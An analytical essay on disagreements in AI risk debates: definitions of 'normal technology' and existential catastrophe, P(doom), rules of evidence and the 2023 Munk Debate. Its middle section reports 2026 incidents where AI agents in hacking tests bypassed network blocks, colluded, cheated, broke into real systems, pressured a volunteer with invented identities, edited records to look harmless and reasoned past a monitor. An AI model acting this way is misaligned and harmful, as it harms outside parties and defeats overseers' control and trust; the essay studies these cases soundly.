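Two forum posts show how readers understood the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any other technology in history, and that it is hard to call such a thing normal. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* notes that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook. People turned to brain work when machines replaced muscle, so the author wonders what will be left for them when machines replace brain work too. The author also worries about having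 misunderstood the view.

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they mainly mean that it will spread at the pace of institutions and that people can control it by familiar methods. When these critics deny that AI is normal, they mainly mean that it will change human life more than earlier technologies did. To that extent, the two sides are disputing different claims. But the question about brain work does not depend on what "normal" means. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a growing share of people's jobs will consist of controlling AI. Whether that would employ most people is a question of fact.

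Even normal₁ combines two claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a person can coherently accept one without the other. The economic argument is that better capabilities won't remove the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this needs no scientific breakthrough and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They wrote that in September 2025, less than a year before the incidents described below.

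### "Existential catastrophe"

People who say "existential catastrophe" may disagree about how it would happen. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two hypotheses. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently reduces humanity's potential. The usual example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which kills people to stop them from switching it off or to use their atoms. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

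The smaller disruptions are mostly what people call ethical or social risks, such as disinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses. Debates about AI usually separate these from existential risks. Kasirzadeh cites an interview in which Hinton distinguished his own fears from those of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whose concerns he did not consider "existentially serious".

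Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". A reader who adopts a definition like this might reject Kasirzadeh's hypothesis without considering whether it is true. The hypothesis is that AI could cause many harms, none of which would threaten civilization alone, that together led to its permanent collapse. Whether this could happen doesn't depend on whether we would call it an "existential catastrophe". Ord's definition may not exclude such a case, since the final collapse could itself be the decisive event. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis differs from the hypothesis of a single decisive event over what would cause the collapse, which is a question of fact.

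The definition matters more if no collapse occurs and people live on, permanently worse off. Ord's wording seems to exclude this outcome, but a definition close to Kasirzadeh's, "an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive", might include it.

The choice of definition can greatly change someone's P(doom). Suppose a person gives a 1% chance to a sudden AI takeover and a 10% chance to a slow collapse, and treats the two as independent. The chance of at least one is 1 − (0.99 × 0.90), or about 11%. That person could honestly report either 1% or 11%, depending on whether they count a slow collapse as a catastrophe. Someone who gives 11% to a takeover and 0% to a slow collapse would also report 11%, but would be worried about a different outcome. In a structured collaboration between worriers and skeptics, the two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a broader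 range of harms.

"Risk" also has several meanings. Kasirzadeh lists an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. A 1% chance that all eight billion people will die is a low probability, but multiplying it by the consequences gives 80 million expected deaths.

People also disagree about who has to survive. Kasirzadeh's definition concerns humanity, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life". If people died out and left behind a flourishing civilization of machines, that would be an existential catastrophe under Kasirzadeh's definition but arguably might not be under Bostrom's. If both sides stopped using the phrase "existential catastrophe", they would still have to decide how bad such a future would be. Banning more words may not help much, because "bad" and "valuable" are close to the basic concepts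 at which Chalmers's test fails. Some of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters on the last premise could come from this kind of disagreement about value.

### AI agents that left their tests

In 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests entered or attacked real systems outside those tests. The two sides agree on most of the facts but not on what to call these incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran one set of tests, and the others belonged to AI companies. The table summarizes three accounts: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

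| Who ran the test | Internet access | What the agents did | The organization's own description |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but the agents got around the block | Worked together without permission and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in order to cheat on the test | Misaligned, and a "warning shot" |
| Anthropic, with an outside partner | Left open by mistake, although the models had been told there was none | Entered real outside systems in four incidents | Misaligned and reckless, with no attempt at concealment |
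| AISI | Deliberately allowed | Took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | "Novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" |

In all these tests, the usual safeguards against hacking were off or reduced so that the testers could see what the models could do. The agents were pursuing the tasks they were given, and nobody had authorized them to attack outsiders. In AISI's most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

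### Alignment, containment or ordinary carelessness

Many people worried about AI risk call the incidents failures of alignment. In *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Scott Alexander concedes several mitigating factors, including that the model was taking a hacking test and was, in a sense, only doing what it was told. But he adds that "that's how misalignment was always going to work". The paperclip machine in the well-known thought experiment also does what it is told. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, makes a different argument in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026): the companies have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to prevent such behavior and still can't. *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company*, a commentary from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, also treats the Hugging Face break-in as evidence of new difficulties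 in alignment.

Others call them failures of containment. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos used the word "containment" for the OpenAI case, and wrote after Anthropic's first disclosure that the lessons were the same. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* argues that the outcome still depends on long-established security basics. Sophos has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it may still be right. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face*, blamed the people who designed the test for measuring success by whether the model reached an objective, relaxing some controls, and underestimating how well it would find an unexpected route.

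A third group compares the incidents to familiar accidents. Azhar's *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (2026) begins with the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's program that spread much faster than its author intended and infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. Two commentaries from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation use different labels. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses a sociologist's term for failures that are almost bound to occur in complicated systems. *On the Loose* (2026), published two weeks later, calls the event an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue".

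Skeptics object most to the word "rogue". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks talk of going rogue obscures the human decisions that made the incidents possible. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) also rejects "cheating" and "hacking". In his view, OpenAI failed to restrict its agents properly, and the agents followed a logical path to an outside server. But OpenAI's account describes agents that questioned whether they were authorized and carried on, and it lists cheating as a primary cause. Higgins would need to dispute the substance of that account as well as its vocabulary.

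In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) offer what they call a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They note that the safety community has mostly seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment.

### What remains when the names are gone

"Failure of alignment" and "failure of containment" are compatible descriptions, and Anthropic uses both. It believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, but it also says that Claude should behave well when other protections fail.

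Both descriptions can be true because the chance of an attack is roughly the chance that an agent is willing to attack outsiders multiplied by the chance that it has a way to reach them. When Anthropic recreated part of one incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If 1% of test environments were accidentally open (an invented figure), the older model would attack in 0.8% of tests and the newer ones in 0.3%. Reducing the share of open environments to just under 0.4% would also lower the older model's rate to 0.3%, without any change to the model.

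This works only if *o* doesn't depend on the agent. That was roughly true of Anthropic's tests, where a mistake left a way out, and of AISI's, where the testers provided one on purpose. It was not true at OpenAI, where the agents found their own way out. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complained to Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures. He thought the only one the cases had in common was a lack of monitoring.

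Without the word "misaligned", people can still disagree about whether the agents had good reason to think they were harming real outsiders and carried on anyway. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic said its first three incidents were closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgment, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

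Anthropic's researchers restarted the models at various points in the original records and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real hardly changed what Claude Mythos 5 did, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Other copies of the same model were much more likely to recognize individual results as signs of a real system when they saw them without the rest of the task. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but treated the attack as permitted by the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the exercise did not permit this.

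Anthropic therefore changed its label because of new evidence, which would make no sense if the dispute were purely verbal. Its new verdict is still fairly narrow. It found biased reasoning and recklessness, which it considered more severe than anything it had reported before but not a new kind of misalignment. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

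That last finding covers only Anthropic's four incidents. In AISI's case, when someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Alexander mentions another case, in which a model came across the answers to a test and Anthropic's researchers, reading its internal activity, found it working out how to cover its tracks.

People also disagree about whether such behavior will continue once companies secure their tests. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Hobbhahn expects it to happen "more and more". This is a disagreement about a prediction, so we will learn who is right if companies report what they find.

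### Which remedy follows

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all responded with some combination of tighter network controls and better monitoring, and the two companies are also changing how they train or test their models for alignment. So the choice of name has not forced anyone to choose a single remedy, and it matters more to how much people expect from each one. AISI recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may exceed its instructions, because "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", and that advice would be sound whatever the model's goals were.

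Independent researchers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the OpenAI case. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If that is right, people who define the problem as containment will be trying to fix the part that gets harder over time.

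Anthropic's tests of its own monitors are the best evidence on this point, since they show one kind of protection failing because of the other. Its newest live monitors reliably caught the behavior in the incidents. But another set, which reads records of a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. This counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control without alignment isn't particularly hard. They could fairly reply that the live monitors worked, and that most of the failures involved basic precautions nobody had taken, such as closing a connection left open by mistake or monitoring a test live, which don't require a scientific breakthrough.

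What people call an incident also affects whom they hold responsible. Some experts say that OpenAI is wrongly blaming the technology, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Martin wants clearer civil liability because people create agents and give them their tasks. "Rogue agent" and "negligent test" suggest different defendants, so the choice of term can influence regulators and courts even when nobody disputes the facts. But neither term rules out the other, since a company can be negligent precisely because it ran a model it knew to be unreliable without watching it.

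### Is this the demonstration skeptics asked for?

For years, skeptics could say that nobody had seen a misaligned AI do anything serious outside an experiment. Alexander argues that people who dismissed the possibility as speculative can now join the discussion about what to do. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that reality is bearing out arguments that were once theoretical. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, has called loss of control the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Higgins rejects the idea that the event could end the debate with skeptics.

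Chalmers's subscripts can also separate two senses of "misaligned". An agent is misaligned₁ if it pursues its assigned task by means its operators would forbid, and misaligned₂ if it tries to gain power or escape human control. The incidents are clear examples of misalignment₁. Mitchell accepts something close to this when she compares them to the unexpected shortcuts that machine-learning systems have long found. They include several real cases with real outsiders as targets, which is the evidence a skeptic about misalignment₁ might have asked for.

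The evidence for misalignment₂ is much thinner. OpenAI reports that some of its agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access and information that might be useful to the group. This is the closest any of the incidents came to the power-seeking in Carlsmith's argument, and it fits Russell's point that a machine with a modest goal can have reason to acquire resources. But the behavior was disorganized, with agents repeatedly getting in each other's way, and it grew out of an attempt to pass a test. *On the Loose* points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's systems.

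Some analysts have set a threshold in advance. Alexander cites Samuel Hammond, who reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, grades loss-of-control risks on a scale instead of using a single yes-or-no label. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the incidents at Level 2 of the institute's scale.

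A worrier and a skeptic can use either approach to write down, before the next incident, what would count as demonstrating each claim. Otherwise the skeptic can raise the standard after each incident, and the worrier can treat any misbehavior as proof of the whole argument. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the change was in the models, which are now capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. People who call the incidents ordinary security lapses and people who call them misalignment can both accept that account.

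## Disagreement about what may count as evidence

Agreeing in advance on what would demonstrate a danger works only if both sides accept the same kinds of evidence, and often they don't. One person supports a forecast with a chain of reasoning about how self-improving software would behave, and the other replies, without calling the forecast false, that no such chain can support it. LeCun did something similar in the 2019 thread when he dismissed arguments about machines that nobody had yet designed.

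### Why this is a question of jurisdiction

Someone who rejects a kind of evidence is objecting to the proceedings rather than answering the charge, like a party challenging jurisdiction in an ancient court. Cicero's *De Inventione* includes the wrong time and the wrong law among the grounds for such a challenge. It does not mention evidence, so the comparison is a slight stretch.

The modern four questions fit such objections poorly. Bowles (2026), in *Using Stasis Theory as a Heuristic for Examining Epistemological Dilemmas*, treats a claim as one of fact if perfect knowledge from every vantage point would settle it. By that test, whether AI will kill everyone before 2050 is a question of fact, but whether a government should rely today on a forecaster's hunch about it is not, because someone who knew the outcome could still call the hunch a lucky guess or a reasonable mistake. The question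 about the hunch comes closest to policy, since it isn't about what to call an event or how bad the event is, but people who accept the same evidence can still want different laws. Bowles leaves out jurisdiction as irrelevant, yet expects researchers to disagree about "structures of validation", which is much the same thing.

Quintilian raises a more serious difficulty. He once taught jurisdiction as a separate category, but dropped it because he nearly always found another question behind it. In one of his examples, a man sues before a praetor, a Roman magistrate, for the return of a deposit. His opponent says the sum is so large that the case belongs before the consuls. They are really disputing whether the sum is too large, which is a question of fact.

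His objection suggests asking people why they rule out a kind of evidence, then separating their factual claims from their other reasons. "Forecasters have no record of skill at questions like this," for example, is a factual claim. Any disagreement left after the factual claims are set aside is about jurisdiction, and it usually concerns how much proof to demand and who has to supply it.

A dispute may be about what counts as evidence if one side declines to answer a question that the other finds clear, or if the two sides name different cruxes. Neither sign is conclusive. People also decline questions because the answers would embarrass them, and two speakers can name different cruxes while accepting the same evidence.

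### Alexander, Narayanan and Kapoor

Both signs appear in an exchange from 2025. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and colleagues disputed six claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay. Alexander and his colleagues expected AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and thought the essay's arguments about what AI cannot do would then be irrelevant. They called this their key point of disagreement, and noted that the essay treated it as a side issue.

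Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander's cruxes were quite different from theirs. They declined to answer point by point because they expected to talk past him in turn. They explained that self-improvement hardly mattered to their case because it would not remove the external limits on AI's power.

This part of the exchange is mostly a dispute about fact, though it looks like one about jurisdiction. The two sides disagree about whether outside obstacles would hold back a self-improving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved, so the question matters more to them than their reply suggests.

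Narayanan and Kapoor's refusal to describe the longer-term future is a better example. When the *AI 2027* authors asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025. When pressed about 2035 or 2045, they declined to answer, calling such scenarios "only a meaningful activity within their worldview". They argued that human choices could still lead to very different futures, and that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have predicted electricity. AI Futures Project also failed to get a probability and a date from them, and guessed from the electricity comparison that they had 50 to 100 years in mind.

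Anyone who proposes a rule of evidence should also follow it. Narayanan and Kapoor's 50-year prediction about jobs covers 2045 and well beyond. They can consistently reject detailed stories while making broad predictions. But that does not excuse them from giving a probability with a date, because such a probability is not a story.

The two sides also disagree about "speculative" risks. As AI Futures Project quotes them, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it was zero all along. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, but not nuclear war, whose probability they think reflects how unpredictable events are.

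Alexander and his colleagues doubt that the distinction holds. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of users put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less and another quarter put it at 40% or more, so the risk of nuclear war has no agreed objective probability either. They also object that Narayanan and Kapoor treat risks unevenly, because the two take seriously the risk that AI will erode social trust, though nobody has a precise model of it.

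Alexander and his colleagues argue mainly about how to act before the evidence is complete. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated its spread and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" noted that the world seldom changes quickly and that the extrapolation relied on unproven assumptions. The growthers were right, which shows that waiting for proof can be disastrous, but this is one case, chosen after the outcome was known. Alexander and his colleagues mention the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, which was a false alarm, and reply that they only want people to weigh uncertain dangers instead of treating the risk as zero.

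The two sides disagree even about how to measure current AI use. Alexander and his colleagues count users, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such figures mix serious uses with routine ones, and they want to know how long people use AI and for what. They cite a survey in which most doctors used AI, but only 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. They observe that each side becomes more certain of its own interpretation as more data comes out.

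### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Growthers and base-raters had counterparts in a much earlier argument about AI. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias how sudden the changes from advanced AI would be. Yudkowsky thought a single project's AI might improve its own software until it overtook everyone else within weeks or even hours, an event that became known as "foom". Hanson also expected very fast change, but thought many organizations would share in it.

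Hanson reasoned from trends and past cases. In *Economics of the Singularity*, an article from the same year, he divided human history into three eras by how long the economy took to double: roughly 250,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold at the first transition and 67-fold at the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Neither earlier jump had let one small group take over the world, so Hanson saw little reason to expect that the next one would.

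Yudkowsky reasoned from the mechanism of improvement. Evolution produced brains and brains produced science, but no brain could redesign itself. An AI that rewrote its own code would apply every improvement to the same system that was making the improvements. He argued that past cases are a good guide to a new one only when the same causes are at work.

Hanson and Yudkowsky each objected to the other's evidence. Hanson wanted people to reason about the distant future only with ideas that had already worked in many nearer cases. This standard allowed the ideas of growth economics but excluded "recursion". Yudkowsky thought we could learn little about other kinds of minds from data on economies run by human brains. Both positions have weaknesses. Hanson's trend contained only two transitions, so his own forecast barely met his standard. Yudkowsky's position relies on a mechanism that nobody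 has observed, which could be used to justify a forecast of almost any speed.

Yudkowsky and Hanson continued to disagree as AI advanced. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players of the board game Go after a few days of playing against itself, without learning from human games. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. Hanson replied that one narrow success was weak evidence about AI in general, and he was still unpersuaded in *AI Risk, Again* (2023). Yudkowsky's argument now depends less on speed, since he and Soares maintain that it holds even if progress is gradual.

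The record since 2008 does not clearly favor Hanson or Yudkowsky. Several companies have stayed within months of one another, as Hanson would have expected. But most of the progress has come from a few general methods rather than many specialized tools, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

### The case against stating a probability

Some skeptics reject P(doom) itself as evidence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on such estimates, but not to researchers or companies using them. They largely accept that one-off events can have probabilities. Their objection is close to jurisdictional in the original sense, because it allows the same number in one forum and bars it from another.

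They see three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic:

- *Induction* uses a record of similar events, as car insurers do. Nothing sufficiently like human extinction from AI has ever happened.
- *Deduction* uses a trusted model. Physics provides one for asteroids, but nobody has one for technological progress and government.
- *Judgment* relies on the forecaster's track record, which reveals very little about rare events.

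A thought experiment supports the last point. Two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never reports anything below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher.

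That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of noise. If both answered the same questions, the number of questions needed would fall to about 10.8/*ε*², where *ε* is the lowest probability that the cautious forecaster will report. With *ε* at 1%, about 108,000 questions would be needed, only about 1,000 of them about events rare enough for the two to differ. The exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than the essay suggests, though still hard. A forecaster who did well on a thousand ordinary rare events might still have no special insight into AI.

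Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on the principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that those who want restrictions must justify their risk estimates. Cappelen and colleagues place the burden of proof on skeptics instead, and no discovery about AI would settle who should bear it.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, objects instead that a single probability conceals how little anyone knows. Lohn, who works at CSET, the Georgetown center that hosted the 2025 workshop, illustrates this with a die that has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. The three hidden faces could show anything.

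At least one face in six has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the extent of 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief. Two faces are certainly blank, so as many as four could have stars, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone asked for a probability might reasonably say 1/3, the proportion of stars among the visible faces. If *C* is the weight of evidence for an outcome, *N* the weight against it and *I* the ignorance left over, the three add up to 1, and

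Belief = *C*, Plausibility = *C* + *I*, probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

The last two rows of the table are Lohn's invented examples, which match the probabilities that a group of skeptics and a group of worriers gave in one study.

| Case | *C* | *N* | *I* | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Possible skeptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50% | 0.1% |
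| Possible worrier | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.9% | 25% |

The skeptic and the worrier give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of 250. Mathematically, they could still assign catastrophe the same Belief, which measures the strength of the evidence for it, and differ over the evidence against it and how much they don't know. But nobody asked the participants for these quantities, and Lohn thinks their arguments point to different Beliefs.

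One problem with the method is that the worrier's 25% depends on tiny amounts of evidence, and would double to 50% if *N* fell from 0.0015 to 0.0005. Another is that the result depends on the rule used to combine experts' views. Suppose one expert puts 15% on catastrophe and another 20%, and each puts the rest on no catastrophe. One standard rule gives a Plausibility of 4%. Another gives 32%, because it counts conflict between experts as ignorance. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming.

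Lohn agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that ignorance dominates this subject but draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a reason to keep probability estimates out of policy. Lohn suggests that so much ignorance may produce alarmingly high Plausibility and so motivate stronger action.

### The forecasters' reply

Scott Alexander defends plain probabilities in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He compares a fair coin, a coin with an unknown bias, and an unfamiliar process with two outcomes labeled at random. The right probability for "heads" is 50% in all three cases, although the person answering knows far more about the first than the last. He argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

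This is compatible with most of Lohn's advice, which is to keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. Alexander offers to call his numbers "shmrobabilities" if people object to the word "probabilities". When the word is dropped, as in Chalmers's test, the remaining disagreement is about whether people should act on the numbers.

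Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, argued that people already act on such numbers, whether or not they state them. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Hickman points out that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is also a forecast, and one can ask how large the increase would be. A government that declines to act because it considers a risk negligible has relied on a low probability, and leaving that number unstated makes it harder to check.

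One of Hickman's examples contains a mistake that nobody could have found if the estimates had been words like "negligible" and "worrying" instead of numbers. Someone puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the original estimate should have been at least ten times higher. This is probably a slip, because Hickman calls the change tenfold when it is a thousandfold, and a tenfold rise would have been consistent with the original estimate.

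Hickman also describes how the Metaculus forecast of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some newspapers and magazines were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that a crowd's forecast can be useful when experts contradict one another. It doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because invasions have many precedents.

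The forecasters are right that a decision still depends on a probability even when nobody states one. But Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that an estimate good enough to reason with may still be too weak to justify restricting other people's freedom.

### Are these deep disagreements?

Some philosophers think that argument cannot resolve disputes of this kind. Fogelin, in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), described disagreements that arise from a clash of framework propositions, beliefs so basic that people use them to judge everything else. Aikin and Talisse, in *Deep Disagreements*, reduce his case to two premises: that successful argument requires a shared background of beliefs, values and ways of resolving disputes, and that people in a deep disagreement have no such background. If both premises are true, these people cannot argue successfully.

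Philosophers have answered Fogelin in several ways. Andrew Lugg thought that people who begin without enough common ground can build it as they argue. Davson-Galle disagreed and, like Fogelin, held that some disagreements may be impossible to resolve. Richard Feldman denied that framework propositions are beyond rational assessment, and counted suspending judgment as a rational resolution. Suspending judgment may be enough in philosophy, but a government that does so about AI still has to permit its development or restrict it. In *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, Godden collects cases, mostly from Wittgenstein, who inspired Fogelin, in which reason helps resolve deep disagreements.

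Whether the AI disputes count as deep disagreements depends partly on how one reads Fogelin. *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (Henderson, 2020) distinguishes a reading on which the parties hold opposed framework principles from one on which they lack common ground. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the exchange fits the first reading fairly well, since they describe two worldviews, each with its own mutually reinforcing vocabulary, epistemic tools and ways of interpreting evidence.

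The second reading fits these debates badly. AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies" and shares their support for transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. The two sides wrote a joint article, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that moderated conversations have worked much better than written rebuttals. Hanson and Yudkowsky had even more in common, including a blog and a belief that rational people should be able to settle their differences. They still haven't settled their disagreement about AI, so a disagreement can last many years without being deep in this sense.

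Rules of evidence can also be tested, at least roughly. The two sides could list past warnings about new dangers, such as COVID-19 and Halley's Comet, and count how often the growthers' rule and the base-raters' rule would each have given the right answer. They would have to agree on the list before counting, or they would end up arguing again about which cases resemble AI. A simple count would also treat a needless alarm and an ignored catastrophe as equally bad mistakes, which few people on either side believe.

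## Disagreement about quality: how bad the risk is and how much is tolerable

Questions of quality include how much worse it is to ignore a real catastrophe than to raise a needless alarm, and whether a 0.1% chance of failure would be acceptable. Bengio raised the second question in the 2019 thread, and nobody answered it. People seldom argue about such questions directly. When one person calls the danger from AI intolerable and another calls it negligible, a listener cannot tell whether they disagree about the size of the danger or about how much danger they would accept.

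To tell whether two people disagree about the size of the risk or about how much risk is tolerable, we can ask both to assume the same probability, such as a 5% chance that AI kills everyone this century. Each then says whether companies should go on building AI as they do now. If they agree, their original disagreement was about fact. If they still disagree, it may be about values, but they should also say what benefits they expect from AI and what they think would happen if the companies stopped, because they may disagree about those facts too. People also tend to slip back to their own estimate halfway through an answer, so it helps to repeat the question at 0.1%, 1% and 10% and see where each person changes their mind.

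### The Munk Debate of June 2023

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell in Toronto. The resolution was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). The table sorts the main claims, drawing on interviews that The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, recorded with all four just before the debate, and on von Wendt's (2023) summary, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Von Wendt openly sides with the worriers.

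| Claim and reply | Question both could accept | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio: superhuman AI may arrive in 5 to 20 years. Mitchell: not in the foreseeable future. | Will superhuman AI arrive within a few decades? | Fact |
| Bengio: malicious people will get hold of it. LeCun: the good side will have more powerful AI. | Will defenders stay ahead of attackers? | Fact |
| Bengio: almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself and control its surroundings. LeCun: people will build machines to be subservient. | Will people keep control of such machines? | Fact |
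| Tegmark: companies and armies that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't. Mitchell: AI won't become capable enough for that. | Will competition force people to hand over decisions? | Fact |
| LeCun: safety is an engineering problem that people will solve. Bengio: they have to take the danger seriously in order to solve it. | Is a danger a "threat" if people will probably avert it? | Definition |
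| Mitchell: these fears have no grounding in science. Tegmark: nobody can simply assume that superhuman AI will be safe. | Which side has to prove its case? | Jurisdiction |
| Mitchell: talk of extinction takes attention from present harms. Bengio and Tegmark: people must attend to the worst case to prevent it. | Does such talk divert attention, and would that be worth it? | Fact and quality |

Only the last row contains a question of quality. On the others, the debaters may have held much the same values. LeCun told The Hub that if AI turned out to be impossible to make safe, "we're just not going to build it". He cited as a precedent nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which engineers seriously considered in the 1950s and then abandoned as too dangerous. Tegmark could accept that standard, but he doubted that companies under commercial pressure would keep to it.

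Tegmark's and LeCun's probabilities were far enough apart to explain their whole disagreement. Tegmark put the risk above 10%. LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which, according to von Wendt, Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Von Wendt originally listed Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10% to 50%, but Bengio wrote in to say that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop. Anyone setting a probability for both sides should check that it refers to the right event.

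Audience support for the resolution fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, and opposition rose from 33% to 36%, so the skeptics won under the rules, which reward the side that gains votes. The result means very little, because the voting system failed in the hall, the organizers collected the second vote by email, and nobody has said how many people replied. Munk Debates also reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but three points is the net change. The totals would be the same if 15% had moved one way and 12% the other.

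The vote also did not measure values. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and considers that a threat would have voted yes, as would someone who puts it at 50%. A resolution that a 1% chance of extinction would justify slowing AI down would have tested how much risk the audience was willing to accept.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

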